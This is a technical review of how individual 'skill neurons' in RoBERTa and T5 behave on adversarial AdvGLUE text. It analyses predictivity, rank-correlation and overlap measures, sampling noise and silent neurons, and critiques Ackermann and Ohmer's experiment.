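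The size of this effect depends on what the researcher compares. The formula multiplies every neuron's distance from one half by the same factor, so in theory the neurons stay in the same order by predictivity unless the model's accuracy is exactly one half. In practice, noise can hide small distances. For two neurons with q = 0.6 and q = 0.9, the predictivities are 0.58 and 0.82 when the model's accuracy is 0.90, 0.52 and 0.58 when it is 0.60, and 0.51 and 0.54 when it is 0.45. With 150 test examples, chance alone typically moves an accuracy by about 0.04, which is enough to swap the two neurons easily when the model's accuracy is 0.45 and sometimes when it is 0.60.

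The formula also helps explain why Ackermann and Ohmer found that almost every neuron's predictivity was higher than the model's accuracy on adversarial data. Predictivity cannot be below one half, so this must happen whenever the model's accuracy is below one half, as RoBERTa's was on all three adversarial datasets. They point out that the best neurons also had higher plain accuracy than the model, so inhibitory neurons cannot be the whole explanation. But even a neuron unrelated to the task will be right about half the time, which is more often than a model with 45% accuracy. It would be more informative to find a neuron that was more accurate than a model above one half. A neuron that follows the output can be at most as accurate as such a model, so one that was more accurate by a wider margin than the luck of picking the best from thousands could explain would violate the assumption behind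 the formula.

That assumption fails whenever the neuron agrees with right outputs more or less often than with wrong ones. Write q₁ for its agreement with right outputs and q₂ for its agreement with wrong outputs. The general formula is

Acc = A·q₁ + (1 − A)(1 − q₂).

The table compares three neurons that all match 90% of the model's correct outputs. The first also matches 90% of the wrong ones, as the simple formula assumes. The second matches half of the wrong ones, and the third matches only 10% because it still predicts the true label.

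| Model accuracy | Accuracy if q₂ = 0.9 | Accuracy if q₂ = 0.5 | Accuracy if q₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

A neuron could agree with the model's wrong outputs half the time if the model tends to make mistakes on texts that leave the neuron's activation close to its baseline. It could agree with them 10% of the time if the attack disrupts later layers, or neurons that the model weighs more heavily. The three neurons look much alike on clean data because the model makes few mistakes there. A researcher can tell them apart by splitting the adversarial examples by whether the model answered correctly and calculating the agreement in each group. This needs no measurements beyond those already used to calculate neuron accuracy.

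### What happens to units in image networks

Researchers studied individual units under attack in image networks several years before anyone did so with skill neurons. Many channels in these networks seem to detect a particular kind of object. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) tested whether such a channel still responds to its object when the image is adversarial. They made ten altered versions of each of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each version targeted a different wrong class and had to fool three networks at once. For every channel, they then compared the ordinary images that activated it most with the adversarial images that did.

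One channel in the network VGG-16 responded to birds' heads in ordinary photographs. Among adversarial images, it responded most strongly to pictures of other objects, most of which the network now classified as birds. It did not respond to adversarial images of real birds. In general, the more specific a channel's concept, the less its response depended on what the image showed and the more it depended on the class the attack targeted.

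The formula suggests a weaker conclusion than Dong and colleagues' claim that such channels do not truly detect objects. Their attack lowered the three networks' accuracy to between 0.02% and 0.32%, and when the output is almost always wrong, any channel that follows the output must follow the wrong class. They also looked only at the 1% of images that activated each channel most, so it is unclear how well its activation would separate the classes over the whole set.

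They then retrained the networks on adversarial images, adding a penalty for differences between the last convolutional layer's activations on an image and on its altered version. Accuracy on the adversarial images rose to 41–46%, and the channels again responded mostly to what the images showed. Because the training directly encouraged both changes, these results don't establish that steadier channels made the networks more robust.

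In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019) used a different measure, the share of channels that matched an object concept in images with detailed labels, and got less uniform results. In VGG-16, this share fell from 34.6% on real images to 6.4% on adversarial ones, but in AlexNet, an older network, it fell only from 17.2% to 10.2%. Adversarial training raised the share on adversarial images to 17.4% in VGG-16, but only from 6.1% to 6.8% in ResNet-18.

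Both papers describe what activates a channel. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) instead followed the channels that matter most to a class through an attack. They altered a photograph of a ski resort so that a network classified it as a bedroom. Channels that detect snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while channels that detect beds, people's heads and sofas became more active in parts of the photograph that showed no such objects. Across many images and classes, the few channels that were important to a class changed most.

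*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024) compares successful and failed attacks on five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. When an attack succeeded, the average activation of the true class's important channels fell and that of the wrongly predicted class's important channels rose, while other channels hardly changed. When an attack failed to change the prediction, activations fell in all groups of channels. The true class's channels therefore weaken in both cases, but only a successful attack strengthens another class's channels.

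This comparison is close to the split between right and wrong outputs that the general formula requires, and it suggests that important channels follow the output when it is wrong. But one of Kulkarni and Weng's two methods for ranking channels selects those whose removal most lowers the network's score for a class. If the network's answer changes from cat to dog, the channels that strongly affect those two scores are the most likely to have changed. Skill neurons do not have this problem because they are selected using the label, not their effect on the output. For the same reason, the result may not apply to them.

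None of these studies shows whether changing particular channels is enough to cause the wrong answer. Coppola and Lee (2024) tested this in *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations*. They ran a network on a clean image and on its adversarial version, replaced a few channels in the clean run with their values from the adversarial run, and let the network finish. In the 16-channel first layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, replacing three particular channels lowered accuracy by 98%, while most of the other 559 possible sets of three had only a small effect. The same channels were vulnerable to two attacks that work in different ways.

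First-layer channels respond to simple patterns such as edges and colours, and a single channel would be a poor predictor of whether an image shows a cat or a dog. An attack can therefore work through units that are not predictive, and the predictive units in later layers may reverse only because their inputs have changed. The damage can also depend on very few units, so a correlation over thousands of neurons could stay high even when the few that determine the answer have changed.

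## How to measure overlap between the clean and the adversarial ranking

Scoring every neuron on clean data and again on adversarial data produces two rankings of the same neurons. If the attack doesn't affect the skill neurons, the rankings should agree, at least near the top. But the apparent agreement also depends on the overlap measure, the number of texts used to compute each score, and how many neurons do nothing.

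### Four measures of agreement

Ackermann and Ohmer used Spearman's rho, which compares the position of every neuron in the two rankings. If d is the difference between a neuron's two positions and n is the number of neurons, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's rho is the Pearson correlation between neurons' positions in the clean ranking and their positions in the adversarial ranking. Tied neurons each receive the average of the positions they occupy together. Rho is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when they are opposite, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

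Spearman's rho counts every neuron equally, so the skill neurons hardly affect it. Suppose the top 1% of neurons keep their exact places while an attack puts all the others in random order. Rho is then 1 − 0.99³, or about 0.03. If the top 1% instead fall to the very bottom and the others keep their order, each moving up slightly, rho is about 0.94, even though none of the original skill neurons is still in the top 1%.

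Comparing only the tops of the rankings avoids this. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked neurons that appear in both rankings' top k. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared neurons by the number that appear in at least one of the two lists. For lists of equal length, a top-k overlap of o gives a Jaccard index of o / (2 − o), so an overlap of 50% is a Jaccard index of only 0.33. Both measures ignore the order within the lists, and if k is 369, both treat a neuron that slips from 369th to 370th place like one that falls to last. The choice of k is arbitrary, so it helps to report results for several values.

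*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi et al., 2023) compared six methods of ranking neurons by how well they represent linguistic properties such as parts of speech. The comparison covered only the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons in a layer, because the order of neurons that have not learned a property is mostly noise. In BERT, Probeless shared up to 66% of its top neurons with a method based on a trained classifier. Another classifier-based method, Ridge, never shared more than 29% with any other method. All six methods ranked the same neurons on the same data, so an overlap of 30% between clean and adversarial rankings means little until we know how much a ranking varies on unaltered texts.

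Some of that variation is harmless. Fan and colleagues found the last layer hardest to interpret because its neurons are highly correlated. If two neurons carry nearly the same information, small random differences determine which ranks higher. A swap between them lowers the top-k overlap without removing any information from the layer. Skill neurons are mostly in the upper layers, so such swaps could affect them too.

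None of these measures can detect a reversal when applied to predictivity, but a correlation of signed accuracies can. For each neuron, the researcher chooses the best prompt token on clean data and keeps it for the adversarial data. The researcher then correlates the neurons' clean and adversarial accuracies, using Acc itself rather than the larger of Acc and 1 − Acc. The invented example below has eight neurons.

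| Neuron | Clean accuracy | Clean predictivity | Adversarial accuracy | Adversarial predictivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| F | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| G | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| H | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The two predictivity rankings differ only in the order of E and F, so rho is 0.98 and the top three neurons are the same. But all three have reversed, and the rank correlation of the plain accuracies is −0.52. Ackermann and Ohmer plotted the distribution of plain accuracies for each dataset, but a distribution cannot show whether individual neurons have reversed.

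The signed correlation can also be misleading. It can be close to zero if half the neurons reverse their relationship to the label and the other half keep it, or if the attack scrambles all of these relationships. Counting how many top neurons kept, lost or reversed their relationship to the label separates these cases.

### How much overlap chance produces

Two random lists of k neurons from a total of N share k²/N neurons on average. RoBERTa-base has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, so N is 36,864.

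| List | Neurons in each list | Shared by chance | Top-k overlap | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 369 | 4 | 1% | 0.005 |
| Top 5% | 1,843 | 92 | 5% | 0.026 |
| Top 10% | 3,686 | 369 | 10% | 0.053 |

The number of shared neurons typically varies by about 2 for the top 1% and about 9 for the top 5%. For lists of 10, 30 and 50 neurons from a layer of 768, the same arithmetic gives an average Jaccard index of 0.020, close to the 0.021 that Fan and colleagues measured with random rankings.

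These chance levels are too low if both rankings place the same layers near the top. If both top 1% lists came entirely from the upper three layers, which contain 9,216 neurons, they would share about 15 neurons by chance instead of 4. Rho calculated across all layers has the same problem, because it rises whenever both rankings place the upper layers above the lower ones. Ackermann and Ohmer avoided this by calculating rho within each layer and averaging the results. However, this average gives lower layers, which contain few predictive neurons, as much weight as upper ones.

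Significance tests on rho also give too many false positives, because they treat the neurons in a layer as independent. With 3,072 independent neurons, a correlation of only 0.04 would be significant at the 5% level. But the same few texts produce all the neurons' scores, so neurons that respond alike have similar chance errors in their scores. Resampling the texts instead of the neurons gives a more realistic range for rho.

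### Noise from small test sets

The small number of available adversarial texts seriously limits this measurement. Wang and colleagues, who built AdvGLUE, kept about 90% of it hidden to protect the test. The hidden part has 1,420 examples for SST-2, 968 for QNLI and 422 for QQP, in which the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Anyone can submit a model for testing on the hidden part, but they don't get neuron activations back, so a study of neurons has to use the public part. This has 148 examples for SST-2, 148 for QNLI and 78 for QQP, according to the dataset card.

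Even these numbers overstate the independent evidence. Apart from a few handwritten ones, the SST-2 examples come from the 872 sentences of GLUE's development set, and the public part uses only a tenth of those sentences, or about 87. Some of the 148 examples must therefore be different alterations of the same sentence.

Small sets inflate predictivity as well as adding random error, because predictivity keeps the best result over all prompt tokens. Ackermann and Ohmer used 100 tokens per prompt. For a neuron that has no information about the label and is above its baseline half the time, accuracy at one token has a standard error of 0.5/√n, where n is the number of texts. If the tokens were independent, the largest of 100 such errors, in either direction, would be about 2.75 standard errors, so the neuron's expected score would be 0.5 + 2.75 × 0.5/√n. If all the tokens gave identical predictions,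 the multiplier would be about 0.8, because the best of 100 results would be the same as any one of them. The table shows both extremes.

| Number of texts | Standard error at one token | Score with independent tokens | Score with identical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 (public AdvGLUE, QQP) | 0.057 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 148 (public AdvGLUE, SST-2 or QNLI) | 0.041 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 872 (GLUE development set, SST-2) | 0.017 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
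| 13,470 (Wang and colleagues' held-out SST-2 reviews) | 0.004 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Real prompt tokens are correlated, so the true floor is between the last two columns. Averaging over five prompts doesn't lower it, because each prompt's score has the same upward bias. The floor could help explain why nearly all neurons seem more accurate than the model on adversarial data, even for T5, which was right about 60% of the time on the adversarial versions of QQP and QNLI.

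The score a neuron gets by chance also differs between neurons. A neuron whose activations vary independently across the tokens has more chances to predict the label by luck than one whose activations rise and fall together. It will tend to rank higher on any small dataset, whatever the labels mean, so two small datasets could produce similar rankings for this reason alone. Shuffling the labels and scoring the neurons again would show how large the effect is, because shuffling removes any real relationship between activations and labels but leaves the correlations across tokens unchanged.

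*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives worst-case limits for errors of this kind in image models. With probability at least 1 − δ, an accuracy measured on n examples is within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of its true value. For one neuron at one token and 148 texts, the 95% limit is 0.11. To cover all 36,864 neurons at once, we divide δ by 36,864, which widens the limit to 0.22. Much of the lead of a neuron at the top of the adversarial ranking may therefore be due to chance.

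### How unreliable scores limit a correlation

Noise also lowers the correlation between two rankings, even if the underlying order has not changed. Write a neuron's measured clean score as X = T + e, where T is its true score and e is an error, and its adversarial score as Y = U + f. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they increase the variances of X and Y but not their covariance. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between neurons, so r(X) = Var(T)/Var(X). Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations gives

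Corr(X, Y) = Corr(T, U) × √(r(X) r(Y)).

Because the true correlation cannot exceed 1, reliabilities of 0.95 on clean data and 0.30 on adversarial data limit the measured correlation to √(0.95 × 0.30), or about 0.53. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and a good approximation for rank correlations.

If neurons only follow the model's output, an attack can lower reliability without changing their true order, because their accuracies move closer to one half while the error from a small sample stays the same size. The table below uses an invented example in which the neurons' true order is the same on clean and adversarial data. The model is right 90% of the time on clean data, the neurons' true clean accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.074, and the clean reliability is 0.95. The adversarial set has 148 texts.

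| Model accuracy under attack | Reliability of adversarial scores | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

A less robust model can therefore show a lower correlation than a more robust one merely because its adversarial scores are harder to measure. But only extreme noise could completely hide a strong agreement. If the two true rankings were identical, the reliability of the adversarial scores would have to be about 0.003 for the measured correlation to be as low as 0.05.

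A researcher can estimate the reliability of neuron scores by splitting the texts into two random halves, scoring the neurons on each half, and correlating the results. Scores from half the texts are noisier than scores from the full set, so the Spearman-Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), is used to convert the split-half correlation r into an estimate for the full set. For example, a split-half correlation of 0.18 becomes 0.31. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) used this method to check maps of how closely language models match brain activity. It repeatedly divided ten training runs into two groups of five, correlated the groups' average maps, and applied the correction. For adversarial text, all altered versions of a sentence should go in the same half, so that the two halves don't share random error from the same source sentences.

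A list of selected neurons can change substantially when the search is rerun with a different random seed. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) used five seeds to search protein language models for the components that detect repeated sequences. In ESM-3, 180 attention heads were selected with at least one seed, and 149 of them (83%) were selected with at least four. For neurons, the figure was only 3,394 of 9,461 (36%), and in a second model, ESM-C, it was 18%. These searches involved no attack, so turnover among neurons near the cutoff is poor evidence that an attack has changed anything.

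Penalising uncertainty can make rankings steadier. *RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output across many texts, then ranks it by the lower end of a statistical range for its average contribution, rather than by the average itself. A neuron that looks important because of a few unusual texts has a wide range, so it ranks lower. The same method could rank skill neurons by a lower limit on their accuracy instead of their best score.

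### How silent neurons inflate rho

Silent neurons, which are inactive on nearly every text, can make unrelated rankings look similar. A silent neuron is almost never above its baseline, so it predicts label 0 nearly every time. On balanced data it is right half the time, which is the lowest possible predictivity. Taking each neuron's best prompt token raises the scores of active neurons by chance, but not those of silent neurons, because they make the same prediction at every token. The silent neurons therefore tie at the bottom of both rankings.

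Suppose a share s of the neurons is silent and the active neurons have completely unrelated orders on the two datasets. Scale the positions so that they run from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, with a mean of 1/2. The silent neurons all have the position s/2, which is (1 − s)/2 below the mean. The active neurons are spread evenly between s and 1, so their average position is s/2 above the mean. Since the active neurons' orders are unrelated, the covariance comes only from the gap between the two groups:

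s × ((1 − s)/2)² + (1 − s) × (s/2)² = s(1 − s)/4.

The variance of each ranking includes this same amount plus the spread among the active neurons, which contributes (1 − s)³/12. Dividing the covariance by the variance, and simplifying, gives

ρ = 3s / (3s + (1 − s)²).

Rho is 0.48 if 20% of the neurons are silent and 0.86 if half are. None of that correlation comes from agreement about which active neurons predict the label. Ackermann and Ohmer suggested this problem as a reason why T5's correlations are generally higher.

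If the active neurons do agree to some extent, with a rank correlation of r among themselves, the formula becomes

ρ = (3s + r(1 − s)²) / (3s + (1 − s)²).

A measured rho of 0.70 then corresponds to r = 0.70 among active neurons if none are silent, r = 0.42 if 20% are silent, and r = 0 if about 34% are silent. Silent neurons raise split-half correlations in the same way, so reliability estimates should exclude them too. They also raise the top-k overlap expected by chance. If half of RoBERTa-base's neurons were silent, two random lists of 369 active neurons would share about 7 neurons instead of about 4.

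Silent neurons may not rank last on unbalanced data. GLUE's development set for QQP has 25,545 pairs of questions with different meanings and 14,885 pairs with the same meaning, so a silent neuron that always predicts "different" is right 63% of the time. An active neuron that carries no information about the label and is above its baseline half the time is right only about 50% of the time, so it ranks below the silent one. The public AdvGLUE set for QQP has only 46 pairs with different meanings and 32 with the same meaning. There, the silent neuron scores 59%, while the active one can score as high as 66% by chance. The two neurons may therefore swap order between the datasets, and silent neurons could then lower rho instead of raising it.

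### Activations that shift as a whole

Because Ackermann and Ohmer kept the clean-data baseline, a uniform shift in a neuron's activations can make the neuron look uninformative. Suppose its activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 1 on positive texts and −1 on negative ones. With a baseline of 0 and balanced labels, it predicts the label correctly 84% of the time. If an attack adds 1 to every activation, this falls to 74%. Adding 2 reduces it to 58%, and adding 3 reduces it to 51%. Moving the baseline by the same amount would restore the 84%.

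Such shifts are plausible in AdvGLUE because some of its distraction attacks add random web addresses or usernames, which could push an activation in the same direction regardless of the label. Distraction attacks produced about 23% of the hidden SST-2 and QNLI examples. Wang and colleagues did not apply them to QQP because the added text might change whether two questions mean the same thing.

Recalculating the baseline on the adversarial texts only partly solves the problem. A mean over 148 texts is uncertain and depends on the balance of the labels, and different attacks may shift the same neuron by different amounts. AUROC, which also measures how well a neuron separates two classes, needs no baseline. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text activates the neuron more strongly than a randomly chosen negative one. In the example above, it is 0.92 before and after every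 shift. AUROC can also show a reversal, because a value below 0.5 indicates that the neuron is more active on negative texts.

AUROC is somewhat noisier than accuracy. When the classes are balanced, Yan and colleagues' worst-case error bound is twice as large for AUROC as for accuracy. The typical errors are much closer. For a neuron that carries no information about the label, measured on 148 texts, they are about 0.048 for AUROC and 0.041 for accuracy.

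AUROC measures how well the label can still be read from the neuron. But later layers have fixed weights, so a large shift in the neuron's activations may disrupt them even if the label is still readable. Accuracy with a baseline fixed on clean data is a rough guide to this disruption, so it makes sense to report both measures.

### A sound protocol

A fair comparison would pair each original text with an altered version, after people have confirmed that the label still holds. AdvGLUE's public files contain the altered text and the label but not the original, so a researcher would have to trace each example back to GLUE or run new attacks. Without the originals, the researcher can't separate the effect of altering the texts from the effect of choosing those texts. Wang and colleagues kept only automatically generated examples that fooled all three of their surrogate models, so the neurons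 may have predicted the labels of the source sentences unusually poorly even before the alterations.

More adversarial texts are also needed, about 625 to reduce the standard error of one neuron's accuracy to 0.02. They are hard to produce because most attacks fail or change the meaning. The typo attack TextBugger was among the more productive, but it gave a usable example for only about 9% of the SST-2 sentences that the surrogate models had classified correctly. At that rate, 625 examples would require roughly 7,000 such sentences.

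The next step is to use a separate set of clean texts to choose each neuron's best token and direction for every prompt, then keep both fixed. The neuron's score on the original and altered texts is then its signed accuracy, averaged over the prompts. Because this score doesn't take a maximum over tokens and directions, lucky picks can't inflate it. AUROC at the same tokens would show whether a low score comes from a shift in the neuron's activations relative to the classification threshold.

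The researcher should then remove neurons that are silent on clean data, using the same cutoff for every model. The researcher should keep neurons that are silent only on adversarial inputs, because the attack may have silenced them. Their number is worth reporting separately.

To measure rank correlation, the researcher should rank the neurons once on the original versions of half the source texts and once on the altered versions of the other half. Rankings from the same texts would share some sampling errors, which could make them look more alike than they are. The researcher can repeat the procedure with many random splits and use split-half reliability within each version to estimate the highest correlation that sampling noise allows. The full set of original and altered pairs is better for counting how often each neuron changes its prediction, because using the same texts makes that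 comparison more precise.

Rankings from unrelated tasks provide a control. If the clean SST-2 ranking correlates at 0.5 with the adversarial SST-2 ranking and at 0.45 with the adversarial QNLI ranking, most of the agreement is unrelated to sentiment. Ackermann and Ohmer made a related adjustment by converting each model's correlations to z-scores, which show how far a value lies from that model's average. This corrects for one model having high correlations overall, but not for differences in reliability between datasets.

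Top-k overlap should be computed among the active neurons in each layer, at several values of k, and compared with two reference points. The lower one is the overlap expected by chance. The upper one is the overlap between two clean rankings computed from separate sets of texts, each as large as the adversarial set. If the two clean rankings share 40% of their top neurons, an overlap of 35% between a clean and an adversarial ranking is only a small drop.

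## The experiment on RoBERTa and T5

Ackermann and Ohmer released their study as a preprint in September 2023 and published a longer version at LREC-COLING, a computational linguistics conference, in May 2024. Besides comparing rankings, they set the skill neurons to zero and measured how much accuracy each model lost.

They used the base versions of both models, RoBERTa with 125 million parameters and T5 with 223 million, and eight clean datasets with two labels each. SST-2, IMDB and Movie Rationales consist of film reviews. QQP has pairs of questions from Quora and MRPC has pairs of sentences from news articles, and the task in both is to decide whether the two mean the same thing. Two datasets ask for ethical judgments, one about justice and one about duties, and the eighth is QNLI. They had also planned to use RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, but dropped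 it because the models were right only 55–60% of the time on clean text, when guessing would give 50%.

Three of the eight datasets have adversarial versions in the public part of AdvGLUE: AdvQQP, AdvQNLI and AdvSST2. Testing two models on each gives six comparisons between clean and adversarial text.

The researchers used five prompts of 100 tokens for each model and clean dataset. One came with the published code they built on, and they trained the other four from different random seeds. They trained no prompts on adversarial text. To test a model on AdvQQP, they gave it the QQP prompts and scored its neurons against the QQP baselines. For T5, they scored only the encoder's neurons.

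### Accuracy on clean and adversarial text

The table shows the models' mean accuracy over the five prompts, in percent, with the standard deviation.

| Dataset | RoBERTa, clean | RoBERTa, adversarial | T5, clean | T5, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 87.1 ± 0.2 | 37.2 ± 4.1 | 88.7 ± 1.1 | 59.2 ± 8.0 |
| QNLI | 90.4 ± 0.2 | 45.1 ± 3.5 | 92.4 ± 0.2 | 60.1 ± 3.1 |
| SST-2 | 98.7 ± 2.6 | 45.3 ± 4.5 | 94.0 ± 0.4 | 45.4 ± 3.3 |

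RoBERTa's 98.7% on clean SST-2 is probably a mistake. The preprint and the published paper both give this figure, but Wang and colleagues got 91.8 ± 0.5 from the same model on the same task. The standard deviation is also suspicious. No accuracy can exceed 100%, so five results with a mean of 98.7 can have a standard deviation of at most 2.6, and they reach it only if four of them are 100% and the fifth is 93.5%. (This divides by five when computing the standard deviation. Dividing by four, the other common convention, still requires four results that average more than 99.7%.)

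A score of 93.5% would be believable, but four perfect or nearly perfect scores suggest an error in the evaluation. One prompt was downloaded and four were new, which matches the split in the scores, though this may be a coincidence. The error exaggerates how far RoBERTa's score falls on SST-2 and may also have affected the neuron scores for that dataset, so RoBERTa's results on QQP and QNLI are safer to rely on.

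Ackermann and Ohmer describe T5 as slightly more robust than RoBERTa because it stays above chance on two of the three adversarial datasets. The evidence for this is good on AdvQNLI, which has equal numbers of each label. If its 148 examples are independent, T5's 60.1% accuracy is about 2.5 standard errors above one half. RoBERTa's 45.1% is only about 1.2 standard errors below one half, and both models are about as close to one half on AdvSST2, so these three results are hard to distinguish from guessing.

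On AdvQQP, 59% of the question pairs have different meanings, so a model that always answered "different" would match T5's accuracy of 59.2%. The paper also reports F1, which rises as a model correctly identifies more pairs with the same meaning and would be zero for a model that always answered "different". T5's average F1 is 48.2%, so it did not give that answer every time. For 78 pairs, these scores imply that T5 correctly classified about 15 of the 32 pairs with the same meaning and 31 of the 46 with different meanings. These counts are approximate because the scores are averages over five prompts. If both kinds of pair were equally common, T5 would be right about 57% of the time, which is too close to 50% to show whether it did better than guessing on so few examples.

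RoBERTa did much worse than a constant answer would. Its average F1 was 39.4%, and by the same calculation it got about 16 of the 32 pairs with the same meaning right and only 13 of the 46 with different meanings. So T5 is more robust than RoBERTa on AdvQQP, though it's unclear whether T5 can still do the task there.

Changing the source of the text does much less damage than an attack. Prompts trained on one clean dataset usually worked well on other datasets of the same type, even when one contained single sentences and the other full reviews. On adversarial data, T5 tended to do best with clean prompts for the matching task, such as the QQP prompts on AdvQQP, but RoBERTa tended to do worse with the matching prompts than with prompts for other tasks. Ackermann and Ohmer found this puzzling. One possible explanation is that a model with a prompt for the wrong task gives nearly random answers,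 about half of which are right. With the matching prompt, RoBERTa performs the task, and the AdvGLUE examples were chosen because they make models fail at it.

They also compared their results with published AdvGLUE scores for models with all parameters retrained for the task. Prompt tuning did no better, so they suggested that the weakness arises in the model's original training and persists however the model is adapted. The comparison is indirect because some of the retrained models were larger versions of RoBERTa and T5.

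### The clean and adversarial rankings

On clean data, both models had only a few highly predictive neurons for each task, mostly in the upper layers. RoBERTa's best neurons were about as accurate as the whole model, and T5's best were as accurate as the whole model or slightly less. On adversarial data, almost every neuron's predictivity was higher than the model's accuracy. This was inevitable for RoBERTa, because its accuracy fell below one half, which is the lowest predictivity a neuron can have.

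Ackermann and Ohmer considered two reasons why a neuron might predict the label on adversarial data without helping the model: it might not encode the skill that the task requires, or the model might not use it. To investigate the first, they computed the rank correlation between the neurons' predictivity on clean data and their predictivity on adversarial data. In T5, the correlations for the three pairs of datasets were between 0.57 and 0.84, and all were statistically significant (p < 0.01). In RoBERTa, they were between −0.01 and 0.07, which is negligible in practice, and only the one for QNLI was significant (p = 0.02).

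RoBERTa's neuron rankings were similar across clean tasks of the same type, which makes its adversarial result striking. The rankings for film reviews from different websites, tested with different prompts, were more similar than those for SST-2 and AdvSST2, even though these two datasets were tested with the same prompts and most AdvSST2 examples are altered SST-2 sentences. Some of this difference must come from the small size of the adversarial datasets, which makes their rankings much noisier.

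Noise could account for most of RoBERTa's result on two of the datasets. If neurons follow the model's output, as the earlier worked example assumed, a model that is right 45% of the time on 148 texts would show a correlation of only about 0.2, even if the true order of its neurons had not changed. Noise is a weaker explanation for AdvQQP. RoBERTa's accuracy there is 37.2%, which is further from one half, so under the same assumptions the correlation would be nearly 0.4, even with only 78 texts. The measured correlation was at most 0.07.

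T5's correlations may instead be too high, because silent neurons can inflate them. If the active neurons' rankings were unrelated, correlations of 0.57 to 0.84 would require 25% to 48% of the neurons to be silent. But silent neurons would raise the correlations between unrelated tasks just as much, and in T5 these were lower than the correlations between similar tasks. After Ackermann and Ohmer converted each model's correlations to z-scores, T5's clean and adversarial rankings still matched strongly and RoBERTa's still did not. So silent neurons probably explain only part of T5's high correlations. The preprint mentions that T5's ranking for MRPC was the one exception to the model's general pattern, because it was not clearly specific to paraphrase tasks.

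The correlation could also be high even if some neurons had reversed direction, because predictivity doesn't measure direction. This is unlikely for QNLI, where all the neurons were inhibitory on both clean and adversarial data. QQP and SST-2 had neurons of both kinds, so the published results cannot rule out reversals on those tasks.

### Setting the neurons to zero

Testing the second possible reason, that the model doesn't use the neurons, requires an intervention. Ackermann and Ohmer suppressed between 1% and 15% of the neurons, starting with the most predictive, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from suppressing the same number of randomly chosen neurons. In RoBERTa, 15% is about 460 of the 3,072 neurons in each layer.

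The preprint contains only tests that suppress neurons on the same dataset used to find them. The published paper adds tests that find neurons on clean data and suppress them on adversarial data, or the reverse. The table gives the results. The three tests that involve adversarial data cover QQP and QNLI but not SST-2, because neither model scored above one half on AdvSST2 even before neurons were suppressed.

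| Where the neurons ranked highest | Test data | Effect on T5's accuracy | Effect on RoBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Larger fall than with random neurons | Larger fall than with random neurons |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | Falls further as more neurons are suppressed | Hard to interpret, as it starts below one half |
| Clean | Adversarial | Larger fall than with random neurons | No more harm than random neurons, sometimes less |
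| Adversarial | Clean | Larger fall than with random neurons | No more harm than random neurons, sometimes less |

These results fit the correlations. In T5, some of the neurons that influence the output on clean text also seem to influence it on adversarial text, while in RoBERTa they do not seem to. The results are better evidence than the correlations alone, because a neuron that predicts the label but has no influence on the output could not produce them.

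However, we can learn little about RoBERTa from the third test. The model's accuracy was 37.2% on AdvQQP and 45.1% on AdvQNLI. Suppose that suppressing its skill neurons left it unable to do the task, so that it gave the same answer to every question. Its accuracy would then rise to 41% or 59% on AdvQQP, depending on the answer, and to 50% on AdvQNLI. Suppression could therefore remove neurons that RoBERTa relies on and still appear harmless, or even helpful.

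The fourth test avoids this problem because RoBERTa's accuracy on clean text is high enough to fall a long way. The neurons that ranked highest on adversarial data were no more important on clean text than random ones. This could mean that RoBERTa uses different neurons on adversarial text, or that the adversarial ranking is so noisy that its top neurons are close to a random selection.

The comparison with random neurons is weak for T5. Suppressing random neurons hardly affected T5 on clean data, and Ackermann and Ohmer attribute this to its sparse activations, since many of the chosen neurons would have been inactive anyway. If half the neurons were inactive, suppressing a random 15% of all neurons would change the activations of only about 7.5%. The highest-ranked neurons are mostly active, so suppressing them may do more damage simply because it changes more activations. A fairer comparison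 would use random neurons that are active on the same texts, or the top neurons for an unrelated task. Wang and colleagues made the second comparison in their noise test, but only on clean data.

Even if suppressing the selected neurons hurt performance more than suppressing random active neurons, that would not prove the selected neurons are specific to the task. Qin (2026) argues in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* that large language models depend on a very small number of critical neurons, and that disrupting them can make the whole model fail. If a few such neurons were among T5's top 15% on both clean and adversarial data, suppressing either group would hurt performance on both, whatever happened to the neurons that predict the label. Smaller groups are less likely to share critical neurons, so the results for the top 1% are more informative than those for the top 15%.

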